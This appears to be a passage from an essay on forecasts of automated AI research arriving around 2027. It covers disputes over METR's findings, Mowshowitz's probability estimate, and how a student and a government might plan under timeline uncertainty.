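His argument that METR studied only AI research also applies to the student, whose choice depends on when AI transforms the rest of the world. If the student thinks automated research has a 50% chance of quickly leading to that transformation, a 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of automated research raises the chance of the short scenario by about 10 points.

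Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting, although he thought most of the moves were in the right direction and overdue. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, slightly below the AI Futures Project's estimate. He and Tadepalli may both be right, about different readers. A reader who had ignored a year of evidence needed to move a long way in November, but one who had kept up with the evidence and then moved again with each new forecast probably moved too far.

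The student loses little by waiting if the answer isn't due until spring, and the dispute over METR's findings may become clearer by then. A student who has to answer next week must use the evidence available. The government gains nothing by waiting, because no likely outcome of the dispute would make the reporting rule a bad idea, and delaying the rule would delay the reports.

Mowshowitz proposes a test that suits the student's decision well. A plan is bad if it assumes that nothing crucial will happen in 2027, or if it depends on everything happening then and has no fallback. The student could pass by taking the job and asking the university to hold the place for a year or two. One reply to *Broad Timelines* gives another reason to lean toward this plan when the options are close. It argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at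 long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon.
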